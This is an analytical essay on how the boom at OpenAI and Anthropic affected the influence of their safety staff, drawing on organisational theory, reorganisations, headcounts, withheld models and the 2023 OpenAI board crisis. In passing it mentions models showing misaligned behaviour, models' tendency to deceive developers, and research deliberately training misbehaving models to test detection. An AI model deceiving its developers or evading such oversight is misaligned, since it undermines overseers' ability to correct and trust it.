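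This view's prediction for companies under financial strain depends on why safety staff lose influence during a boom. If the cause is wealth, they should regain some influence when sales slow, hiring stops and their shares no longer seem worth protecting, though investors would gain a stronger hold over the company. If the cause is rivalry, a company that is short of money because it has lost customers to rivals should treat its safety staff worse than it did during the boom.

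A pivot to a new source of revenue should weaken safety staff early, because the company sets up the new department and brings in outside partners before much of the money arrives. If Hitzig is right, the company would first weaken the rules that limit the new product. But if the company turned instead to customers who inspect its safeguards before buying, as a bank might, its safety staff could become part of the sales effort, with more influence over the safeguards those customers check than over anything else.

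## The view that accidents, laws and formal powers matter more than money

Some people think safety staff usually gain influence when an accident, a law, a customer's demand or a public scandal makes the company need their skills, and lose it when the need passes. Customers who inspect safeguards, for example, can strengthen a safety team whether the company is booming or nearly bankrupt. Written powers matter because they can preserve some of that influence after the need has passed.

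On this view, a company's fortunes affect the influence of safety staff only through events such as accidents and new laws. A boom might bring more users, and with them more accidents and more attention from legislators, which would strengthen safety staff, but without such effects it would not change their influence. If two companies doubled their revenue in the same year, and one company's model had helped someone break into a hospital's computers, only that company would start consulting its safety staff before setting launch dates.

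### Why some departments have more say than others

The view resembles an older theory about departments in ordinary companies. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) traced a department's power to its place in the division of labour rather than to the personality or rank of its head. Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989) that the theory started from a suggestion by Michel Crozier, in France, that power goes to those who control areas of uncertainty.

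In this theory, a contingency is something one department needs that depends on what another department does. The more contingencies a department controls, the more power it has. KBManage's *Strategic Contingency* quotes the 1971 paper's example of an engineering department that has power because it quickly repairs breakdowns that hold up everyone else. A department's control depends on the combination of how well it copes with uncertainty, how central its work is, and how hard it would be to replace.

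A safety team copes with uncertainty when it can tell executives something they need to know and could not easily find out otherwise, such as whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A team that answers "we can't rule it out" leaves them almost as uncertain as before, even if that is the honest answer. So safety staff may gain more influence from confident answers than from accurate ones. They can also lose influence by preventing every accident, because executives may stop worrying about accidents and feel less need for the team.

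Medcof (1997), in *Strategic Contingencies and Power in Networks of Internationally Dispersed R&D Facilities*, divided centrality into how much a unit interacts with other units and how soon the firm would stop operating if the unit stopped work. Safety teams differ greatly on the second measure. A company might have to take its product offline the same day if the monitors that block misuse failed, but customers might not notice for a year if its alignment researchers stopped work. A rule that no model may launch without a risk test immediately makes the evaluators central, because the launch has to wait for them.

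The last condition is that the work itself be hard to get elsewhere. A boom may make researchers expensive to replace, as supporters of the prosperity view argue, without making their tests any harder to buy from a contractor. Even a law could weaken safety staff if it required outside evaluation, because executives might decide they needed fewer evaluators of their own, unless they wanted them to answer the outsiders' questions.

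Hickson and his colleagues tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which all had the same easily understood departments, and he described the results as clear. Later support was weaker. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. Clegg's *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* argued that the theory was still open to the long-standing complaint that research of this type neglects how power is exercised in organisations. This complaint matters for safety staff because executives have some choice about which uncertainties to treat as urgent, and an executive who doesn't regard deceptive models as a problem has no need for people who can detect them.

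### When formal powers outlast the need

Written rules can help safety staff keep the influence they gain after an accident, which they would soon lose if influence depended only on how much the company needed them. Salancik and Pfeffer argued in *Who Gets Power* that authority, regulations and centralised control tend to shield an organisation from the demands of its surroundings. They meant this as a warning, since a department can keep its privileges long after the company has stopped needing it, but it could be an advantage for safety staff. If executives grant a veto in the month after an accident, it still applies two years later, when people are no longer frightened, unless someone has rewritten the rule.

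Some formal powers at banks grew during the financial crisis. *Chief risk and compliance officers increasingly vetting business activities* described a survey by the Economist Intelligence Unit after the crisis began. It recorded an 11% increase in respondents who said that their chief compliance officer could intervene alone to curtail a transaction, a 9% increase for chief risk officers, and a 4% decrease for chief executives. Many banks were short of money at the time, so this is evidence against the view that safety staff need prosperity to have influence. But the banks' emergency was about financial risk, their risk officers' area of expertise. An AI company that runs out of cash has no similar reason to turn to its alignment researchers.

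### What ethics workers reported in 2023

The fullest evidence from inside technology companies comes from *Minimum Viable Ethics*, by Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024). Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Five of the companies had at least 80,000 employees, and the other three had 3,000 or fewer. Half the interviewees worked at social media companies and half at firms that sell to businesses. Most were engineers or product managers, and five were contractors or volunteers.

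Ethics workers had little authority over products. One applied scientist, whose team had three months to reduce the risks of an important product before its launch, remembered being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Ethics workers had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because a measurement doesn't force a product team to give anything up. Another worker's team had added a fairness measure to the company's system for testing product changes, but could not make anyone act on the results. Several interviewees thought the final decision rightly belonged to the product managers.

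Formal reviews strengthened ethics workers in negotiations, up to a point. At some companies, products had to pass an ethics review before release, as well as reviews for privacy and security. At one company, the process was optional at first and staff had to ask teams to take part, until support from leaders made it compulsory. But the scientist with the three-month deadline worked at a company that already had clear guidelines and release procedures. In a dispute over another product, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team accepted stricter limits elsewhere but kept the disputed feature, which it saw as a selling point.

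The most effective argument was the law. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Some companies had whole teams to document models or address unfairness in ad delivery, because existing or expected laws covered this work. The remark about lawyers is one person's opinion, though, and the researchers did not seek out legal staff who could have said how often they prevailed.

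Legal backing also narrowed the work. Staff who moved to compliance had less time for subjects that no law covered, such as explaining a system's decisions to its users. A product manager said there was "virtually no way" to start work that addressed no near-term legal risk and would badly hurt the product. If the same thing happens at companies building frontier models, evaluators may gain influence over the dangers that laws cover but lose it over others.

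Crises gave ethics workers more power than usual. During elections, public unrest or a scandal over a product, product teams let them act quickly and change systems more drastically. Most of this power was temporary, but some of the measures lasted. One engineer's method for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content during such periods grew into a broader project. Some rushed fixes were poor. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of a new product, and the list broke some of its other systems. At more than one company, staff had known about faults that later made the news, but fixing them had not been a priority before the release.

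Money also had a direct effect, which counts partly against the view, because interviewees described losses that can be explained without an accident or a change in the law. They said executives could abolish teams "overnight". Several of the interviewees lost their jobs, some before the study began and others after their interviews. Teams that survived scaled back their plans when the company came under economic pressure, and product teams that had cooperated with them stopped doing so. After one company laid off a senior ethics employee, a volunteer took over some of that person's work.

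A defender of this view could answer that companies cut ethics work because executives thought it optional, and would have spared work the law required. Ahlawat and her co-authors reported that companies saw ethics work as optional, but they didn't compare job losses in compliance with those in other ethics work. Their interviews also took place before the boom of 2025 and 2026, during a period of layoffs and a rush to add generative AI to products, so they are better evidence of how strain affects ethics workers than of what happens when a company has plenty of money.

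*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger body of research, 161 studies, and also suggests that law and customers matter. In some studies, work on explaining how systems reach their answers won support once customers visibly wanted it. The prospect of regulation also led companies to create roles and set aside money before laws took effect. But start-ups struggled more than large companies to support such work because they were fighting to survive, which again suggests that money matters in its own right. Few of the studies dealt with generative AI, and the reviewers called for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may be different.

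### Can rich companies write their own rules?

An obvious objection to this view is that money can influence laws. A prosperous company can pay for lobbyists and support sympathetic candidates, so a boom may weaken laws that would have given its safety staff influence. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections of November 2026. That is less than a quarter of 1% of what Anthropic alone raised in its public offering. Lobbying has grown too. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported that the two companies together spent a record $3.17 million on it in the second quarter of 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk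 antitrust* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) linked that quarter's rise to the prospect of stricter regulation.

These totals don't show what the companies asked for. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly proposed laws on testing, so some of the money may have gone towards promoting stricter rules. The spending also achieved less than the donors might have hoped. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) supported Republicans in November, most of whom lost. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $27.9 million of spending by groups that oppose most AI regulation and $44.4 million by groups that favour more safety or are hostile to the industry. In an exit poll she cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major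 factor in their vote. Candidates lose for many reasons, but these results give legislators some cause to fear voters as well as donors.

Companies can also shape a law less openly, by deciding what it means in practice. Ahlawat and her co-authors call this "legal endogeneity", a term from legal scholarship. When a legislature passes a vague rule, companies create offices, forms and review procedures, which regulators and judges eventually accept as proof of compliance. For example, the European Union's data protection law lets a company process personal data if this serves its "legitimate interests", a phrase its lawyers can interpret broadly.

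This would be a bad outcome for safety staff, and outsiders would find it hard to spot. The company would hire more safety staff and give them official duties, but its launches would go ahead much as before. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Deng and colleagues found that companies in finance, health care and recruitment often formally required fairness tests without providing the expertise or support to do them properly.

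Supporters of the view can reply that this is a problem with vague laws. Ahlawat and her co-authors recommend specific standards, which legislators would write with academics, civil society and industry, and real penalties for breaking them. A company could not satisfy a numerical limit on errors, for example, by setting up a committee. But lawmakers don't yet know what numerical limit to put on, say, a model's tendency to deceive its developers, so they may have to rely on procedures for some time.

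The objection that money shapes the law is more convincing over a decade than over a month. When a safety team asks to delay a launch, revenue will not change the law in time to affect the decision. Over several years, however, a rich industry can influence both the text of the law and its interpretation. Money may therefore determine how much the law helps safety staff, even if money has no direct effect on any single launch.

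### Where the three views disagree

The three views differ on five points that evidence could help to settle.

| Point in dispute | Prosperity strengthens safety staff | Prosperity weakens safety staff | Accidents, laws and formal powers matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does growth bring authority? | Yes, because executives can afford more tests and delays | No, because delays cost more and testing time shrinks | Only if growth brings accidents, laws or demanding customers |
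| Do formal powers hold when money is at stake? | More often at companies that can afford to wait | Less often as the cost of waiting rises | Yes, if someone outside the company can enforce them |
| Does financial strain hit safety first? | Yes, especially long-term research | It depends on whether wealth or rivalry had weakened safety staff | It hits work that no law or customer requires |
| Does leaving or speaking out work? | Yes, while safety staff are hard to replace | Rarely, because unvested equity keeps people quiet and in place | When it causes a scandal or reaches a regulator, which whistleblower laws make easier |
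| How long does the effect of an accident last? | Longer at a company with a valuable brand to protect | Until a run of successful launches restores confidence | Until the need passes, unless it has led to a lasting rule |

Cuts to long-term research during a bad year would fit two of the views, since such research is slow to pay off and seldom required by law. A clearer test would be a company that grew quickly for a year or two without a serious accident, a new law or a change in what its customers wanted. The incidents of 2026 make such a company hard to find among the leading developers, so earlier years may be more useful. If executives at a struggling company gave safety staff a veto after an accident, when the company could least afford a delay, it would be hard to argue that authority depends on having money to spare.

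## What growth did to safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 is a fairly close example of a company that grew quickly without a serious accident. Investors valued it at about $86 billion early in 2024 and at $157 billion that October. In those two years it founded its best-known safety team, broke it up and then closed another. The effect of growth is hard to isolate because the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. This changed who had power at the company for reasons that had little to do with revenue.

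Anthropic started smaller than OpenAI and grew faster. It raised $124 million in its first funding round in May 2021, and about five years later investors valued it at $380 billion, according to Dubach. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported that by August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was an estimated $47 billion, against about $40 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, so if growth also weakened the influence of safety staff at Anthropic, founders' indifference to safety would be an unlikely cause.

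OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more often, and its former staff have talked about it more.

| Date | Change to OpenAI's safety teams | Size of the business |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Founds Superalignment and promises it computing power | ChatGPT is eight months old |
| May 2024 | Disbands Superalignment | Valuation of about $86 billion |
| October 2024 | Disbands AGI Readiness | Valuation of $157 billion |
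| February 2026 | Disbands Mission Alignment | About $24 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025 |
| July 2026 | Puts safety teams under a research executive; head of safety systems leaves | Preparing to list its shares |
| August 2026 | Head of ethics leaves | About $40 billion in annualised revenue |

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The team planned to build a model that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. Other models would help people judge its work. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to check that its tests caught them. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing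 power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The team never got close to the 20% of OpenAI's computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team published one well-known experiment, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but had to shelve more ambitious ideas. A *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, put the team's share at between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of it was on the oldest machines with the worst chips.

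The 1% or 2% and the promised 20% are shares of different totals, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI delivered a tenth of its promise or less. The pledge was a share of the computing capacity the company had secured by July 2023, while the later figure is a share of the capacity it had when the team was using it. Suppose OpenAI had spread the 20% evenly over four years, at 5% of the July 2023 capacity a year. If total capacity then tripled, that year's instalment would be about 1.7% of the new total, and on this reading a team with 1.7% would be exactly on schedule. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a small amount at first with most of it in the fourth year. The announcement also pledged the computing power to superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so OpenAI could have counted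 work done by other teams.

It is still hard to believe that OpenAI was on schedule to meet its commitment. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to drop the matter because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had been on schedule, she could have told him so. The pledge was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in a single month, so even if the company had kept it in full, the amount would have shrunk as a share of total computing power as the company grew.

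Growth is one possible reason for the refusals. The researchers believed that the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Another possible reason is that the team had lost its sponsor, Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work after the reinstatement. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had the standing to win arguments about chips. This fits Salancik and Pfeffer's finding at the University of Illinois that power mattered most in allocating the scarcest resource. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board fight, but a sixth said it had existed from the start. If the sixth is right, the board fight cannot explain most of the shortage.

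Altman's own opinions may also have mattered. He told the *New Yorker*, according to Tech Brew, that his outlook was at odds with much traditional work on AI safety. A chief executive who thinks a line of research is unpromising may refuse to fund it however well the company is doing.

Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool" for OpenAI. One view holds that prosperity strengthens safety staff because scarce researchers can bargain for resources. These researchers did get a large promise while they were in demand, but they had no way to enforce it. By the time they knew the chips were not coming, they had spent months at the company, and the only sanction left was to resign, as both leaders did in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote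 that safety work should focus more on rigorously testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

### Two years of reorganisation

In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April. He said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 of them remained by August. He described "people sort of individually giving up". His count is one former employee's estimate, and it leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products. Some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar research. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record.

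OpenAI added formal safety oversight while this group shrank. In May 2024 it created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Altman sat on the committee with three other directors, so it was not much of a check on him at first. In August the company appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, as a director.

OpenAI next closed its AGI Readiness team, whose head, Miles Brundage, advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage left in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team's work went to the company's new chief economist and that Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research independently, which does not explain why the team had to close.

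In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other divisions (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*). The company called this a routine reorganisation, and it may well have been, since the team's job was largely to explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public. The closure is weaker evidence about safety staff than the headlines suggested.

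OpenAI made a deeper change in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. After the reorganisation, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the reorganisation in a memo obtained by the Wired reporter Maxwell Zeff. He wrote that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals. The company's stated reason for the reorganisation was therefore the same growing speed of launches that people who think prosperity weakens safety staff regard as the main danger.

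Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy had all left within about a month that summer, and that one insider saw the exits as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Brockman described the changes as a shift in corporate focus, and another source said he wanted a team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. OpenAI was not singling out safety, but the same turnover probably harms safety staff more, because a new sales chief arrives with revenue targets that everyone understands, while a new head of ethics has to build relationships from scratch.

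The fate of the Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff elsewhere in the company. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all reported to the head of safety. Engadget understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team, a job he had held for about five months (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Nobody appears to have been laid off.

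### Does a merger weaken a safety team?

OpenAI's explanations in 2024 and 2026 both rested on the claim that safety researchers do more good when they work closely with the people who build models. The claim has some merit. After Superalignment ended, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the team apart from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, because separation can create a feeling of us versus them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Engineers who choose the training data can also avoid a problem that a separate evaluator would find months later, when fixing it would delay a launch.

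But the head of a merged team has two jobs. Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety, so if a test result threatens the schedule, she has to settle alone a disagreement that two executives might otherwise have taken to Altman. The Next Web also objects that after the changes to Preparedness no single team had the whole picture, a danger that Rasmussen's ferry example illustrates. A merger also makes the company harder to check from outside. Superalignment was a named team with a stated allocation, so reporters could ask whether it got its 20%, but nobody can easily ask what share of a combined research budget goes to safety.

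The 2026 merger at OpenAI, which moved the separate safety team under a research executive, probably took less formal power from safety staff than critics feared. They had no veto to lose, because the company's rules already let leaders release a model against the safety group's advice. A team with a veto would have lost more. I expect such mergers generally to help with choices made early in a model's development and to hurt when safety staff want to stop a launch that the head of research supports.

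The evidence for either half of that is thin. The departures that Kokotajlo described were well under way about two months after the May 2024 merger, but many of those people may have been leaving anyway. Weeks after the 2026 merger, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking ability, so the new structure did not stop the company from showing restraint. The Next Web points out that OpenAI never said who made that decision. In November, four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, began evaluating OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

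### Anthropic loosens one rule and keeps another

Anthropic has no comparable record of closing teams. It gained from OpenAI's troubles, which Lazzaro (2024) thought might be helping it attract researchers. Leike joined in May 2024, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to focus on alignment, followed in August. Pressure at Anthropic shows most clearly in its rules.

On 24 February 2026, the month investors valued it at $380 billion, Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause with one that depends on how close its competitors are. People with backgrounds in safety defended the change publicly. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who had served as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, told *Time* magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued. Holden Karnofsky, who had funded AI safety research for years before joining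 the company, also argued for the new version.

This makes it hard to say whether safety staff gained or lost influence. A binding promise became weaker during a boom, as pessimists would predict. But if influence means changing what the company does, and safety advocates wanted this change, then they had influence and used it to loosen the rule. Other safety staff may have objected and lost. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who built safeguards at both companies had publicly quit earlier that month, though they did so before the new policy came out. Kaplan's argument was about rivals, not money, which supports the suspicion that competition weakens safety commitments more than wealth does.

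Three days later, on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to loosen a different rule. Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not give up two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The same day, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. That left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but able to sell to other agencies while the cases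 continued.

Even if the department had paid all $200 million in one year, the contract would have been worth about 0.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August. The larger danger was that defence contractors would also stop buying Claude for their other work. A company with six months of cash left might have given in, so the refusal is decent evidence that money lets leaders keep to a principle. It is much weaker evidence about the influence of safety staff, because Amodei led the refusal himself and did not need persuading.

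Anthropic refused the Pentagon but relaxed its commitment to pause in the same week, most likely because the refusal lost it only a customer, whereas pausing alone could have lost it its place among the leading developers. Without that place, in the founders' view, the company would have no reason to exist. If that explanation is right, wealth helps a company keep commitments that lose it money, but does little to protect those that would make it fall behind its competitors.

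### Counting safety staff

The most widely quoted estimate of how many people work on AI safety comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that they might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, worked full-time on safety. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. That leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, so Anthropic had at most that many.

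| | Full-time safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies | About 373 | Over 11,000 | 3.4% |
| OpenAI | About 200 | Over 4,000 | Under 5% |
| Anthropic | At most about 170 | About 2,000 | At most 8.5% |

Anthropic's staff total comes from an earlier column by Olson, reposted in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (englundmacro, 2026). OpenAI's total follows from its plan to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of 2026, described in *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026). Unless OpenAI also hired more safety staff, they would drop to 2.5% of its workforce.

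Olson called her count a rough estimate, and Mentat objects that the category has no definition. A count of full-time safety workers would miss engineers who spend two days a week on filters against misuse, and 300 such engineers are equivalent to 120 full-time staff. Differing definitions also make it hard to compare counts over time. Kokotajlo's 30 people in 2024 and Olson's 200 in 2026 don't establish rapid growth, because he counted only those working on AGI. The number of safety staff at OpenAI has probably risen since 2023, but it is unclear whether their share of all staff has risen or fallen.

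Job advertisements give a better idea of the direction of change, though not of the level. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) compares positions open in early March 2026 with those open a year before. Sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research of every kind, including safety, made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies around 700 openings, roughly 200 of them in sales and related jobs. Olson counted about that many people in OpenAI's entire safety workforce.

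Denain and Hutcheson warn that an advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. But the figures support the claim, at Anthropic as much as at OpenAI, that growth surrounds safety staff with colleagues whose targets depend on sales. The figures can't show whether those colleagues win arguments with safety staff, and a salesperson in Tokyo, for example, has no vote on a launch.

### Models the companies held back

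Both companies withheld a valuable model during the boom, which suggests that safety staff kept some influence as the companies grew. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected partners, including leading cybersecurity companies, instead of releasing it to everyone. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the partners needed time to repair them. OpenAI slowed one model in August, later shelved a launch of Astra after it failed safety tests, and also paused some training.

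Other motives could also have contributed, since a restricted release saves chips and calling a model too dangerous to sell attracts publicity. But Anthropic gave up sales to the general public while OpenAI was competing for the same customers, and on the pessimistic view that kind of sacrifice should become rarer.

It is harder to say whether delaying models for safety became rarer, because both companies had also held models back when they were poor. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over most of 2019 for fear of misuse. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, months before ChatGPT showed how much such a product could earn. Those delays cost little in lost sales at the time. The delays in 2026 cost far more, and the dangers were also far better documented, so counting delays before and after the boom would not show whether executives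 had become more or less willing to wait.

There are also cases on the other side. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the week Heidecke's departure became known, even though it said the model showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones. Safety procedures had also failed before most of the money arrived. According to the *New Yorker*, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and Altman did not mention it to the board during hours of briefings. Several years earlier, when OpenAI was negotiating for Microsoft's investment, Amodei's top safety condition was that OpenAI keep its promise to stop competing and help any rival that got close to AGI first. As the deal was closing, he discovered that it let Microsoft block such a merger. Altman has said he does not remember the confrontation that followed. Amodei lost that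 argument because OpenAI needed money.

### Limits of a comparison between two companies

OpenAI and Anthropic grew rapidly in the same years, sold similar products and competed mainly with each other. No similar company went without growth in that period, so there is no comparison to show what would have happened to their safety teams otherwise. The two companies also aren't independent cases, because safety staff move between them. When Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, one company lost a safety leader and the other gained one, so comparing the two would count his decision twice. Staff also move from Anthropic to OpenAI, as Scandinaro did in early 2026.

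OpenAI's fortunes in the summer of 2026 are also hard to label. The company was booming, with revenue up by two-thirds since the end of 2025, but it was behind Anthropic, changing its strategy to catch up and preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these could have caused the exits and mergers of those months, so supporters of each of the three views could cite them as evidence.

There is also more evidence about OpenAI than about Anthropic. OpenAI's internal disputes have become public through a fight over its board, a long series of critical former employees and, in October 2026, the dismissal of safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Fewer of Anthropic's disputes have become public, which might mean that its safety staff win more often, or only that fewer of them have left and talked.

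Within these limits, the evidence fits neither the simplest version of the prosperity view nor that of the pessimistic view. OpenAI made its largest promise to safety researchers at the start of a boom and did not deliver it during several years of growth, which counts against the first. Both companies held back models when they had the most to lose by waiting, which counts against the second. The comparison gives more support to a narrower claim, that leaders of rich companies will spend money on safety more readily than they will lose ground to a rival. Testing this properly would take a company far enough ahead to pause without being overtaken, and neither company has been in that position since the boom began.

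## Whether boards and trusts can hold out against investors and employees

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five days later he had his job back and most of those directors had lost their seats. Their legal right to dismiss him was never in serious doubt, but they could not keep to the decision once staff and investors turned against it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since rewritten the rules on who controls them, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public under its new rules.

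### Five days in November 2023

At the time, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove another director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier that year, leaving six, so four votes were enough. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and co-leader of the Superalignment team, cast one. The other three votes came from directors who worked outside the company, namely Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre on security and technology.

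OpenAI's board gave Sam Altman five to ten minutes' notice that it was firing him. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, found out only shortly before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the chairman, and three senior researchers resigned that day.

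Over the weekend Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. The Verge reported on Saturday that the board had agreed in principle to resign but had missed a deadline to do so. On Sunday Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati and two other executives wanted a new board. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company.

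On Monday Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign, probably to join Microsoft, unless the board stepped down. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in the dismissal. By Wednesday the two sides had a deal. Altman returned as chief executive and accepted an investigation into his conduct, but neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined it.

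### What the staff stood to lose

Thrive was about to lead a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that Altman's dismissal had put the sale at risk, and later that it would go ahead after his return. How much a typical employee stood to lose depends on how much of OpenAI the staff owned, which is not known. Each 1% of the company was worth $860 million, or about $1.1 million per employee. If the staff owned 10%, the average holding was worth about $11 million. Early employees presumably held much more than recent recruits, so the typical holding would have been smaller than the average.

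Employees risked little by signing the letter. If the board gave way, nobody would have to leave and the share sale could proceed. If it refused, the signatories could expect jobs at Microsoft. Employees who stayed under a new chief executive risked owning shares in a company that had lost most of its researchers. Unvested equity usually discourages people from threatening to leave, but here it encouraged them, because the value of their shares seemed to depend on Altman. Staff seemed almost certain to leave if the board overruled them, and losing them would have wiped out nearly all of the company's value.

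Some safety staff must have signed too. Only about 25 employees did not sign, and Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people worked on the safety of AGI. If that number is right for November 2023, at least five of them signed, even if every other employee did. The safety staff had a colleague with a vote on the board, which is more formal power than most safety staff will ever have. Even so, most employees, including some of the safety staff, did not stand by the board's decision.

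### Money or silence

Some people conclude that financial interests outweighed the board's legal power. Investors could not outvote the directors, so they and the staff made it too damaging for the directors to hold out. Others think the board lost because it never explained its decision. Boards of valuable companies dismiss chief executives fairly often without losing their workforce, so the money at stake cannot be the whole explanation.

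The directors had more evidence than they made public. According to the *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and documents at the board's request. The dossier accused Altman of a pattern of lying to managers and directors, particularly about safety. The directors may have kept quiet to protect their sources or avoid a lawsuit, but the staff had to choose sides on the basis of one vague sentence from the board.

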